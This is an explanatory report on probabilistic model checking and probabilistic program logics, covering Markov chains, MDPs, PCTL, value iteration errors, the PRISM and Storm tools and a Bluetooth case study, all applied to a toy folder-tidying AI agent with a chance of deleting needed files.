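# Probabilistic model checking and probabilistic program logics applied to AI agents

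## Agents and environments as random systems

Probabilistic model checking and probabilistic program logics are two families of mathematical methods for calculating how likely a partly random system is to do something its designers want or want to avoid. Both take a precise description of the system, called a model, and produce a probability or a proven limit on one, such as the chance that a network loses a message or that a robot reaches its charging station. Computer scientists began developing these methods in the late 1970s, at first for algorithms that make random choices, and have more recently applied them to AI agents.

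An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. In a language-model agent, a language model reads a description of the task and the events so far, then writes the next action, such as a command that moves a file. The same request can lead to different actions, and the surroundings also vary, so the methods in this report treat the agent and its surroundings as one random system.

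### Testing and verification

Software is ordinarily tested by running it, but each run of an agent is only one sample from many possible runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a test may pass once and fail the next time without any change to the agent, and that a developer may be unable to tell whether the failure came from a real defect, an unlucky sample or a temporary condition of the environment. Repeating the test helps, but it can take many runs to reveal a rare failure. An agent that does serious damage in one run out of a thousand has about a 90% chance of getting through a hundred test runs without an incident.

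McIver and Morgan (2020), in *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs*, start from computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. They argue that ordinary testing cannot even show the presence of bugs in randomized programs, because correct programs also produce odd runs. This is slightly too strong, since enough runs do expose a wrong probability, as they acknowledge. But the evidence then consists of statistics over many traces (a trace is the recorded sequence of steps in one run), from which programmers can rarely find the faulty line of code.

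Verification covers all runs of a model. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) describes it as proving a property once for every input or behaviour, instead of checking behaviours one by one, which is infeasible when there are very many. A model can describe infinitely many runs with finite lists of situations and probabilities, so a calculation on those lists covers every run.

Any such calculation needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) labels these S, E and Φ. The verifier outputs yes if the property holds and no if it doesn't, typically with a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property. In the paper's main example, S models a self-driving car, E models the traffic around it, and Φ requires the car to keep a minimum distance from every other object.

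Φ in this example concerns the whole car and does not mention the neural network that recognises pedestrians. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system in this way, because correct recognition is very hard to define mathematically and a minimum distance is easy. The same advice suits language-model agents. Nobody can define a good plan formally, but "the agent never deletes a file that someone needs" is clear enough once the formal model marks which files are needed. For a random system, the property usually has to include a number too. An agent with any chance of deleting a needed file violates "never", so the useful specification (the formal statement of what must or must not happen) sets a limit, such as "the chance of ever losing a needed file is at most 5%".

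### Where an agent's randomness comes from

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains the process with a toy customer-support agent. The model computes a score for every possible next token, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a component called the decoder draws one token at random. The toy agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, passes the case to a human with probability 0.202, asks a question with probability 0.142 and refuses the request with probability 0.019. A setting called temperature controls how concentrated these probabilities are. Halving it raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, and doubling it lowers that probability to 0.453. The model computes each new token from text that includes the tokens already drawn, so one different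 draw can lead to a different command, a different reply to that command, and a different rest of the run.

Changing memory is another source of variation. Before each step, the agent assembles the model's input from the conversation, stored notes, retrieved documents and the list of available tools. If any of these has changed, the model receives a different input even when the user types the same words. The environment's responses also vary independently, for example when a colleague edits a file, a web page changes or a request times out.

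Engineers can suppress some of this randomness. The decoder's draws come from a deterministic number generator, so a fixed starting value (a seed) reproduces them under otherwise identical conditions. At temperature zero, the decoder normally stops drawing and takes the highest-scoring token. Neither measure makes a deployed agent repeatable, as Hydari and Iqbal stress, because the web pages it reads can still change. Providers also process many users' requests in one batch, and the make-up of the batch can alter the rounding in the arithmetic enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities themselves differ between runs, significantly for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much less near 0 or 1. Any fixed probability in a model of an agent is therefore an approximation.

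### The folder example as a Markov chain

Suppose an agent must tidy a shared folder. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7. With probability 0.25 it fails harmlessly, perhaps because the file server refuses a connection, and the agent tries again. With probability 0.05 the agent deletes a file that someone needs, and the run ends. The probabilities are invented and combine all the sources of randomness above.

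A state describes everything the model includes about the agent and its environment at one moment. States in *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitoring system for language-model agents, also cover both. The folder model includes very little, so it needs only three states: *working*, *tidied* and *lost*.

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another that depend only on the current state. A diagram of the folder chain has three circles, one for each state. The run starts in *working*, which has an arrow to *tidied* with probability 0.7, an arrow back to itself with probability 0.25, and an arrow to *lost* with probability 0.05. *Tidied* and *lost* each have a single arrow back to itself with probability 1, the usual way to show that nothing further happens.

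If the next state depends only on the present state, the tenth attempt has the same odds as the first. A real agent keeps its error messages in memory and might do better after a failure, or become more reckless. A modeller who suspects this can split *working* into "no failures yet", "one failure" and so on, each with its own probabilities. A Markov chain can represent this kind of memory as long as its states record it, which requires more states.

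The chance of ever losing a file is higher than the 0.05 on the arrow, because each harmless failure leads to another attempt that could delete one.

### Choices without odds

The agent does worse on a busy server, where an attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, fails harmlessly with probability 0.5 and deletes a needed file with probability 0.1. If the operators knew how often the server is busy, and that its condition varied independently between attempts, they could average the two sets of figures and keep a Markov chain. But they may not know this, because backups start at odd hours and other people use the server unpredictably.

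The model then needs a choice with no assigned probability, called a nondeterministic choice. The analysis takes the best or worst case over all the options. Writers on software testing often use "nondeterminism" for any variation between runs, including variation from token sampling. In verification, the term covers choices whose odds nobody knows, such as the server's condition, but not random events with known odds, such as a coin flip.

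A Markov decision process (MDP) combines them. In each state an action comes first, and the action fixes the probabilities of the next state. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, define an MDP by these ingredients:

- a finite set S of states, with one initial state s₀;
- a finite set Act of actions, of which only some may be available in a given state;
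- a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and the probabilities for each available action add up to 1;
- a set of labels, and a function that attaches them to states, so that a property can refer to, say, every state labelled "file lost".

A Markov chain is the special case with exactly one available action in every state. In the folder MDP the state *working* offers two, one for each condition of the server:

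| Action in *working* | to *tidied* | back to *working* | to *lost* |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet server | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| busy server | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Before each attempt the environment picks a row, and chance then picks a column. *Tidied* and *lost* keep their loops.

A policy is a rule that determines which action to take in each state. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, while a general one may depend on the whole history of the run. Once a policy fixes every choice, only probabilities remain, and the result is a Markov chain called the induced chain. "Always quiet" induces the chain from the previous section. "Always busy" induces a chain with the same three states and the probabilities from the second row. "Busy on every second attempt" is also a policy, but its chain needs extra states to count attempts.

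In most work on AI, a policy describes the agent's choices. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Gross et al., 2026) describes a set-up in which the agent picks an action and the environment draws the next state at random. Fixing the agent's policy turns the MDP into an induced chain. In the folder example, the probabilities already include the agent's behaviour, and the policy describes the environment's choices instead. The mathematics is the same in both cases. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys applications in which the choices represent an attacker's moves or the order in which parallel processes take their turns. Designers look for the best policy when they control the choices, and otherwise guard against the worst one.

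The worst case depends on what the chooser knows. McIver and Morgan show this with two coins. The first is flipped and lands heads with probability p, and an opponent sets the second to either side. If the opponent chooses after seeing the flip, it can always make the coins differ, so the guaranteed chance of a match is zero. If it must choose before the flip, the guaranteed chance is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Computer scientists call such a choice demonic, after the imagined opponent. In the folder example, the environment chooses the server's condition before each attempt, knowing how earlier attempts ended but not how the coming one will.

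In older uses of verification, such as checking device drivers, engineers often avoid probabilities by modeling the environment as a process that may do anything within stated constraints. Seshia and colleagues expect this to fail for AI systems, because a model in which the surrounding traffic may do almost anything produces too many spurious bug reports to be useful. In the folder example, if each attempt could end in success, harmless failure or deletion, with no probabilities attached, the worst case would be a deleted file on the first attempt, for a careful agent and a careless one alike. Probabilities can distinguish the two agents, but someone has to supply them, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that AI systems operate in environments that their designers know at best partially.

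### Two traditions and the proposals for AI safety

The methods come from two lines of research, both of which began with programs that deliberately use randomness. One grew out of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "never" and "eventually". According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, algorithms for computing the probability that a program satisfies such a statement date from the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove randomized algorithms correct. Logics with explicit probability limits, such as PCTL, followed, and applications spread from computer networks to biology and robots. The other line began with work on the meaning of programs. Dexter Kozen's *Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (1979) treated a program as something that turns a starting state into a probability distribution over final states. As McIver and Morgan recount, Dijkstra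 had allowed programs to choose between options with no assigned probabilities. Kozen replaced this with choice by fixed probabilities, and McIver, Morgan and their colleagues later allowed both kinds in the same program. Such a program describes an MDP, so the two lines of research study the same systems with different techniques.

Proposals to use this work for AI safety date back to about 2016, when Seshia and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper for a workshop on safety and control for AI. They called for probabilistic logics because many learning algorithms give probabilistic guarantees, and pointed to a variant of the MDP that represents uncertainty about the transition probabilities. Wing made a similar case in 2020.

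Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most sweeping proposal in *Provably Safe Systems*. They argue that control over very capable AI has to rest on mathematical proof, since even the most intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. They consider passing evaluations for known risks necessary but not sufficient. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in all models has a proof. From this, and from the finite number of states of any computer, they conclude that a safety property without a proof must have some violation, which a capable adversary may find. They propose hardware that runs only programs carrying a machine-checkable proof of compliance. The research problems at the end of the paper include "probabilistic program verification", which calls for proofs that bound probabilities, proofs that a program has learned and drawn inferences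 correctly from specified data, and proofs that "undesirable outcomes have probabilities below specified limits".

That item is one short paragraph and offers no method, yet an agent like the folder tidier depends on it. Each attempt has some chance of deleting a needed file, so the most anyone can prove is a limit on that probability, not that a deletion will never happen. Such an agent is still in tension with the rest of the plan, because a language-model agent has a neural network at its centre. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that deployed systems with proofs would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings looked too messy to verify. The folder model describes only how often the network leads to each result, so it avoids having to verify those inner workings, but a proof about the model applies to the agent only as far as those frequencies are right.

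Few researchers have used probabilistic methods to verify AI agents so far. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. Thirteen were based on temporal logic and one, *ProbGuard*, on Markov models. They call this a gap, given how random these agents are. The count is rough because a single reviewer selected the studies, and a repeat search later found eleven relevant ones that the selection had missed.

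## Probabilistic model checking with PRISM and Storm

A probabilistic model checker is a program that calculates whether a Markov chain or an MDP meets a specification. PRISM and Storm are both widely used and can handle models with millions of states. The folder agent has only three states, so a reader can follow the whole calculation by hand.

### Requirements in PCTL

A limit of 5% on the chance of losing a needed file could apply to one attempt, to three attempts or to a run of any length. Even on a quiet server, the folder agent meets this limit only for one attempt. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a formal language that expresses each reading as a different formula. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published PCTL for Markov chains in 1994, and Andrea Bianco and Luca de Alfaro extended it to MDPs a year later.

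PCTL has state formulas, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a single run. The whole grammar fits on two lines, as Abate shows in *PCTL Model Checking for MDPs*:

- state formulas: φ ::= true | a | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P⋈p [ ψ ]
- path formulas: ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ | φ U φ

Here *a* is a label such as *lost*, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⋈ stands for one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. The formula P⋈p [ ψ ] is true in a state if the probability that a run starting there satisfies ψ meets the bound ⋈ p. X φ ("next") means that φ holds in the following state. φ₁ U φ₂ ("until") means that the run reaches a state where φ₂ holds, and that φ₁ holds in every state before it. U≤k also requires the run to reach that state within k steps. According to PRISM's *The P operator*, each transition in a Markov chain or MDP counts as one step.

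Two common abbreviations are F φ ("eventually"), short for true U φ, and G φ ("always"), which means φ never fails. Requiring at most a 5% chance of ever losing a file is the same as requiring at least a 95% chance of never losing one, so a checker that handles F can also handle G.

PRISM's *Property Specification* adds an operator R for expected rewards. A reward is a number attached to a state or a transition, and a run collects rewards as it goes. Despite the name, a reward often measures something to be minimized, such as time, money or the number of attempts.

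The table lists one requirement for each operator, along with its value when the server is always quiet and the worst value the environment can cause by choosing the server's condition before each attempt.

| Operator | Requirement | In symbols | Quiet | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next | The next attempt loses a needed file with probability at most 5% | P≤0.05 [ X lost ] | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| bounded until | With probability at least 90%, the agent tidies the folder within three attempts and loses nothing before that | P≥0.9 [ ¬lost U≤3 tidied ] | 0.919 | 0.7 |
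| until | The same, with any number of attempts | P≥0.9 [ ¬lost U tidied ] | 0.933 | 0.8 |
| eventually | The agent ever loses a needed file with probability at most 5% | P≤0.05 [ F lost ] | 0.067 | 0.2 |
| expected reward | A run takes at most 1.5 attempts on average | R≤1.5 [ F (tidied ∨ lost) ] | 1.33 | 2 |

In an MDP, a requirement has to hold under every policy, so the checker compares an upper limit on a probability with the maximum over all policies, and a lower limit with the minimum. On a quiet server the agent meets every requirement in the table except the one on ever losing a file, but in the worst case it meets none of them.

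The expected-reward formula uses ∨ ("or") to count attempts until the run ends either way. With *tidied* alone as the goal, the result would be infinite, because one run in fifteen never reaches *tidied* and PRISM defines the expected reward as infinite whenever the probability of reaching the goal is less than 1.

State formulas can also contain one another. P≥0.95 [ G P≤0.05 [ X lost ] ] requires that, with probability at least 95%, the agent never enters a state from which its next step has more than a 5% chance of losing a file. The checker first finds and labels all the states where the inner formula is true, then checks the outer formula like any other.

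Linear temporal logic (LTL) can combine several temporal operators in a statement about a single run, which PCTL cannot do because it needs a P around every temporal operator. For example, for an agent that asks for permission to delete files, P≥0.99 [ G (asked → (¬deleted U replied)) ] requires that, with probability at least 99%, every request gets a reply and the agent deletes nothing before the reply arrives. To check such a formula, a tool turns it into a small state machine that tracks how far the run has got through the pattern, and adds the machine's state to each state of the model. The tool then again computes the probability of reaching certain states, but in a larger model.

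### Computing a reachability probability

Most of these formulas reduce to a reachability probability, the chance that a run ever enters a given set of target states. For the folder agent, the target is *lost*.

The checker first searches the model's graph by following arrows backwards from the target. A state that the search never reaches has no path to the target, so its probability of reaching the target is 0. In the folder chain, this applies to *tidied*, whose only arrow leads back to itself. A similar search finds the states from which a run reaches the target with probability 1. *Lost* is one of these, but *working* is not, because some runs from there end in *tidied*.

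For MDPs, the searches must also account for policies. When PRISM computes a maximum probability, it assigns a state 0 only if no policy can reach the target from that state, and 1 if at least one policy is certain to reach it.

These searches check only whether arrows exist, not the numbers on them, so rounding errors cannot affect the result. They also determine values that the equations do not. The only arrow from *tidied* loops back to it, so its equation is x = x, which every number solves. The graph shows that the right value is 0.

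*Working* is the only undecided state left. Let x be its chance of ever reaching *lost*. An attempt leads to *tidied*, back to *working*, or to *lost*, so

x = 0.7 × 0 + 0.25 × x + 0.05 × 1.

This gives 0.75x = 0.05, so x = 1/15, or about 6.7%. In a larger chain, every undecided state s has an equation of the same form, x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′), where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. A million undecided states give a million linear equations, which the checker solves together.

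A deadline simplifies the calculation. The chance of losing a file within one attempt is 0.05. Within two attempts it is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0625, and within three it is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.0656. The checker repeats this step for each attempt the deadline allows. Most of the risk comes in the early attempts because few runs need a fourth.

In the MDP, the worst case satisfies

x = max(0.05 + 0.25x, 0.1 + 0.5x),

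where the first expression belongs to the quiet server and the second to the busy one. The solution is x = 0.2: at that value the quiet row gives 0.1 and the busy row gives 0.2. With a minimum in place of the maximum, the solution is 1/15. Whatever the server does, then, the risk lies between 1/15 and 1/5. The general equation is x(s) = max Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), with the maximum over the actions a available in s.

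The environment could also use a policy with memory, such as making the server busy on every second attempt, starting with the first. The risk is then 1/7, which is below 0.2. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) recalls the general theorem that some memoryless policy always reaches the maximum. A checker can therefore ignore policies with memory for this kind of question. It still cannot try every memoryless policy, because 40 states with two actions each allow more than a trillion of them.

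Three standard methods avoid trying every policy. Linear programming finds the smallest x that is at least as large as each expression in the maximum. For the folder agent, this means x ≥ 0.05 + 0.25x and x ≥ 0.1 + 0.5x, which simplify to x ≥ 1/15 and x ≥ 1/5, so the smallest x is 1/5. Policy iteration starts from some policy, computes its value, and changes any choice that would make the value larger. If it starts from "always quiet", with the value 1/15, one busy attempt would raise the risk to 0.1 + 0.5/15 ≈ 0.133. It therefore switches to "always busy", computes the value 0.2, and stops because no change would increase it. The third method, value iteration, is the most common.

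### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration starts with the value 1 for the target and 0 for every other state, then repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand side of the equation. After k rounds, each state's value is the maximum probability of reaching the target from that state within k steps. For the folder agent's worst case, the values are 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 and so on. They approach 0.2 from below but never reach it, so the program needs a stopping rule.

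The checker usually stops once two successive rounds differ by less than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.03. The values rise by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025, so the checker stops at 0.175. If the operators require a risk of at most 0.18, it reports that the agent passes, although the true worst case is 0.2.

A threshold of 0.03 is far coarser than those used in practice. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, the default is one millionth, relative to the size of the values. With that setting, the calculation runs for 20 rounds and stops at about 0.1999998, which is close enough for almost any purpose. But a small threshold only ensures that the last step was small, and the remaining distance to the true value can be much larger. In the folder model, the last step and the remaining distance are equal because a busy attempt leads back to *working* with probability 0.5, so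 each round halves the gap. If that probability were 0.99, the remaining distance would be 99 times the last step.

Published examples show larger errors. Quatmann and Katoen constructed a small MDP in which the correct probability is 0.75. With a threshold of one millionth, PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the threshold. Lowering the threshold to a hundred-millionth improved the result to 0.7497, but a user cannot determine from the output how low the threshold needs to be. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the error, because they used the same method and returned the same result.

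In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues tested a 41-state MDP that Haddad and Monmege had devised. The correct answer is 0.5, but PRISM returned about 0.1943, and another checker, MRMC, returned 0. The paper also reports inaccurate results on standard benchmarks, so the problem is not limited to models built to provoke it.

*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) gives a practical reason why the tools kept this stopping rule for so long: on most of the case studies people had tried, value iteration converged fast enough to keep the final error below the threshold. For a safety limit, however, the remaining errors are dangerous. The values start at zero and rise, so a calculation that stops early underestimates the probability and can make a risk look acceptable. It can't make a success rate look better than it is, so this error won't make a requirement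 such as "the agent tidies the folder with probability at least 90%" pass wrongly.

### Two-sided iteration and exact arithmetic

Haddad and Monmege proposed to run the calculation twice, once from below and once from above. The second calculation, which starts at 1 for every undecided state, gives values that never fall below the true answer. Together the two calculations enclose it, and the method is called interval iteration. For the folder agent's worst case:

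| Round | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.19375 | 0.225 |

After the third round, when the plain method stopped and passed the agent, the answer could be anywhere between 0.175 and 0.3. This interval contains the limit of 0.18, so there is no verdict yet. After the fourth round, the lower bound exceeds 0.18, so the agent has definitely failed.

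The program stops when the gap is less than twice the tolerance and reports the midpoint, whose error is then guaranteed to be less than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.03, this happens after round 5, and the midpoint is about 0.209. A user with a strict limit should still compare the limit with both ends of the interval, because the midpoint and the true value can be on opposite sides of the limit.

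Interval iteration needs a preparation step in models where a run can stay in one part of the graph forever. Suppose the server could also be down, in which case the agent waits. *Working* would get a third row that leads back to *working* with probability 1. The calculation from above would then take the maximum of 0.6 and 1 in the first round and stay at 1 in every later round. To prevent this, the checker finds each group of states in which some policy can keep a run forever, merges the group into a single state, and keeps only the actions that lead out. This leaves the maximum probability unchanged and allows the calculation from above to decrease.

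Guaranteeing the result can also take a lot of time. On the example where PRISM and Storm had returned 0.7248, interval iteration gave a correct answer in both tools but took roughly 300,000 rounds. The current version of PRISM reports an error after 10,000 rounds by default, so a user would have to raise the limit for a model like this one.

Quatmann and Katoen's own method often needs fewer rounds. It tracks the chance that the run has reached the target within k steps and the chance that it is still undecided. For the folder chain after one attempt, these are 0.05 and 0.25. Dividing 0.05 by 1 − 0.25 gives 1/15 as an estimate of the chance that a still undecided run will eventually reach the target. The total chance of reaching it is then 0.05 + 0.25 × 1/15, which is also 1/15. The estimate is exact here because *working* is the only undecided state. With several undecided states, the smallest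 and largest of these ratios give lower and upper bounds on the answer. In Quatmann and Katoen's benchmarks, the method was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration.

*Optimistic Value Iteration* describes a method that needs less computation. The program runs the plain method until it appears to have converged, guesses a slightly higher value, and tests whether the guess is an upper bound. For the folder agent, a guess of 0.205 becomes 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.205 = 0.2025 after one more round. Because the value went down, the true answer can be no higher than 0.205. A guess of 0.19 would go up to 0.195 and fail the test. After a failed guess, the program has to iterate further and guess again, and on difficult models many retries can make it slower than the alternatives. In *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) compared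 the available methods and concluded that optimistic value iteration is a sensible default, with others preferable in particular settings.

Rounding is a separate source of error. Computers normally store numbers such as 0.1 as binary approximations, and the small errors can accumulate when a model contains very small probabilities. Storm's --exact option makes it calculate with fractions, for the models and properties that support this. The folder chain then gives exactly 1/15, but the running time can increase considerably. Exact arithmetic alone does not correct errors caused by the stopping rule, since 0.175 is still the wrong answer when written as 7/40. It must be combined with a method that solves the equations. One such method takes an approximate result, looks for a simple fraction nearby, and checks that the fraction satisfies every equation exactly. From 0.1999998 this would lead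 to 1/5, and substituting 1/5 into the equation for the worst case confirms it.

PRISM still uses plain value iteration by default for MDPs. Interval iteration has been available since version 4.4 in 2017, but users have to select it. Anyone relying on a probability close to a safety limit should therefore check which method produced it.

### PRISM

Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and David Parker created PRISM. Work on it began at the University of Birmingham in 1998, and the first public release followed in 2001, according to a talk by its developers, PRISM (2024). The team moved to Oxford in 2007. By 2024 there were more than 400 case studies. The current version, PRISM 4.11, was released on 9 October 2026 as free software under the GNU General Public License.

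Besides Markov chains and MDPs, PRISM accepts models in continuous time, where events happen after random delays. It also accepts models with clocks, models in which the agent sees only part of the state, and models that give a range for each probability. An extension called PRISM-games handles models with several players who have different goals.

Users describe a model in the PRISM language, and the tool builds the states and transitions from the description. This is the complete folder MDP:

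```
mdp

module folder
  s : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 = working, 1 = tidied, 2 = lost

  [quiet] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.25:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=2);
  [busy]  s=0 -> 0.4:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [stop]  s>0 -> (s'=s);
endmodule

label "tidied" = s=1;
label "lost" = s=2;

rewards "attempts"
  s=0 : 1;
endrewards
```

The first line gives the type of model. The module's only variable, s, has three possible values and makes up the entire state. Each line with an arrow is a command. The condition before the arrow determines when the command is available, and the part after it lists the possible new values of s with their probabilities. A prime marks the new value, so s'=2 means s becomes 2. Two commands are available when s is 0, which is how the language expresses a nondeterministic choice. The rewards block counts the attempts by adding 1 for each visit to *working*.

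The model becomes a Markov chain for the quiet server if dtmc (for "discrete-time Markov chain") replaces mdp and the busy server's command is removed.

Larger models consist of several modules. The server could have its own, with a variable for its condition and commands that change it. In the PRISM language, a module can read the variables of all the others but write only to its own. Commands with the same name in different modules run together, so an agent's request and the server's response can form a single step. The number of states can grow quickly, because any combination of values of the modules' variables may be a separate state.

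A property can ask for a number or for a verdict. The following properties refer to the listing, with the correct answers on the right:

| Property | Meaning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pmax=? [ F "lost" ] | highest chance of ever losing a needed file | 0.2 |
| Pmin=? [ F "lost" ] | lowest chance | 1/15 |
| Pmax=? [ F<=3 "lost" ] | highest chance within three attempts | 0.175 |
| P<=0.05 [ F "lost" ] | is the chance at most 5% under every policy? | false |
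| R{"attempts"}max=? [ F s>0 ] | highest expected number of attempts | 2 |

If a model has several initial states, PRISM returns the range of values across them, and a verdict of "true" means the property holds from all of them. For an MDP, it can also generate the policy that produces the best or worst value. In the folder example, that policy is "always busy", which shows the operators where the risk comes from. They might then let the agent work only when the server is quiet.

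### Storm

Storm comes from RWTH Aachen University in Germany. Its developers released the source code on 20 January 2017 and celebrated the project's tenth anniversary in 2022, according to Storm's news page. *A STORM is Coming* (Dehnert, Junges and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a new model checker with exchangeable parts. The developers announced the current version, 1.14.0, on 20 August 2026 (Storm, 2026).

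Storm analyses Markov chains and MDPs in discrete and continuous time. It reads the PRISM language, so the listing above also works as input for Storm. According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020), it also accepts models in the JANI exchange format and programs in the probabilistic guarded command language, a small language with random choices. Its other inputs include fault trees, which are diagrams that show how component failures combine into the failure of a whole system, and Petri nets, which describe processes that share resources.

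The tools differ mainly in how people use them. PRISM has its own modelling language, a graphical interface and a simulator, which suit someone building and exploring a model by hand. Storm has several command-line programs for different kinds of input and a Python library, stormpy. Users can swap the solvers and the internal representation of the model, and researchers can call Storm's algorithms from their own code. This suits projects in which another program generates the model, for example from a trained policy. One of the Storm programs handles models that use symbols for some probabilities. If d is the chance of deletion and r is the chance of a harmless failure, the risk in the folder chain is d/(1 − r), and a designer can see from the formula how much each probability matters.

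Since 2026 the tools have also shared a file format, UMB. A UMB file contains every state, action and probability in a model, whereas a PRISM file is a short description from which the checker has to construct the states. pmc-tools' *The Unified Model Binary Format* compares a UMB file to a compiled program. Any program that can list a model's states can write a UMB file without using the PRISM language.

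### An exhaustive check of Bluetooth

In the mid-2000s, PRISM's developers and a colleague in Paris used the tool to analyse part of the Bluetooth standard. Two Bluetooth devices cannot exchange data until one has found the other, and Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues wanted to know how long this takes in the worst case (*A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery*).

The searching device sends short messages on 32 radio frequencies, divided into two groups of 16, and switches between the groups every 2.56 seconds. The other device listens on one frequency for 11.25 milliseconds and then sleeps for most of a second. If its frequency is not in the group that the searching device is using, it receives nothing. Both devices keep changing their frequencies, on different schedules. After each reply, the listening device waits for a random time, one of 128 equally likely values, so that two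 devices whose replies have collided are unlikely to collide again.

This wait is the only random element. The rest depends on where the two devices are in their schedules when the search begins, which can't be known in advance. Their possible positions combine to give 17,179,869,184 initial configurations. Simulation would involve picking some of these at random, which requires an assumption about how likely each one is. Duflot and colleagues computed the result for all of them.

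The slowest first reply takes 2.57 seconds and occurs in 860,160 of the configurations, when the listener sleeps four times before it hears anything. For two replies, the worst expected time is 5.18 seconds. Only 518 configurations, about one in 33 million, lead to it, so a simulation from random starting points would probably never have found them. Parker, in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, regards finding such corner cases as a traditional strength of exhaustive analysis, especially where random events interact with unknown choices.

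The study also tested a simpler calculation, which combines the waiting times for the first and second replies as if they were independent. In the exact results, a listener that has slept before its first reply is less likely to sleep before the second, so the two times are not independent. But the error was small. If every initial configuration is equally likely, the exact chance of two replies without any sleep is 46.1%, and the simpler calculation gives 45.5%.

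A single model with all the initial configurations was too large for the researchers' computer, which had one gigabyte of memory. They divided it into 32 Markov chains, one for each frequency on which the listener could start. For one reply, each chain had about 3.4 billion states, yet PRISM built it in less than a minute and analysed it in one or two seconds.

This was possible because the same patterns of sending, listening and sleeping recur throughout the model, and PRISM used a representation that stores a repeated pattern once. On average, according to PRISM, a chain with 3,440,187,794 states took up 267.8 kilobytes. A list with an entry for every state would not have fitted into memory.

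The researchers also simplified the model by hand. While the only listener sleeps, nothing random happens, so they replaced the 2,012 time steps of each sleep with a single transition that has the same effect. They also worked out in advance whether the listener would hear anything during its next scan, and skipped the scan if it would not. In one experiment, these and similar changes reduced the model from 941 billion states to 3.4 billion, and the checking time from more than 15 hours to 2 seconds. The modeller must understand the system well enough to know that such changes leave the answer unchanged.

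The Bluetooth standard specifies the frequencies, the timing and the distribution of the random wait, so the researchers did not have to estimate any probabilities. No such document specifies the folder agent's 0.05 probability of deleting a needed file in an attempt.

Even for Bluetooth, the researchers had to limit the model to one listening device and leave out radio interference. Going from one reply to two multiplied the number of states by about 16, and each of the 32 chains then took 80 minutes to build and 165 minutes to check. For three to five replies, they obtained some results by dividing the initial configurations more finely, but this required so many separate checks that they did not complete an exhaustive analysis.

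## Logics for randomized programs

A model checker works through states, so it needs a model with finitely many of them. A program logic instead applies rules to the program's text, statement by statement, and one proof can cover infinitely many starting states, such as one for each possible number of folders. However, someone has to supply the central idea of the proof for each loop.

### From conditions to expected values

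Tony Hoare published the original program logic, which has no probabilities, in 1969, and *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces its later development. Its statements have the form {P} S {Q}, meaning that if condition P is true before program S starts, then Q is true when S ends. Hoare's first example divides x by y by repeated subtraction, with r as the remainder so far and q as the quotient so far. The loop can run any number of times, so the proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that stays true through every pass, in this case x = r + y·q. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which leaves r + y·q unchanged. The loop stops once r is smaller than y, and at that point q and r are the correct quotient and remainder.

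For the folder agent, the natural Q is "no needed file is lost". Some runs violate it, so the statement is false, and Hoare's logic cannot express how likely a loss is. In 2002, Jerry den Hartog and Erik de Vink kept true-or-false conditions but allowed them to include probabilities, as in "x is 2 with probability 1/3".

In the 1980s, Kozen had instead replaced the condition with a function that assigns a number to every state. A condition such as "a needed file is lost" becomes a function that is 1 in states where the condition is true and 0 elsewhere, and its expected value at the end of a run is the probability of a loss. The function can also measure a quantity, such as the number of files left or the money spent.

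McIver and Morgan built their calculus on this idea and, in a 2005 book, introduced the terms now in use. The postexpectation f is the function to be averaged over final states. The weakest preexpectation of a program C, written wp(C, f), gives the expected value of f after running C from each initial state. Runs that never end contribute 0.

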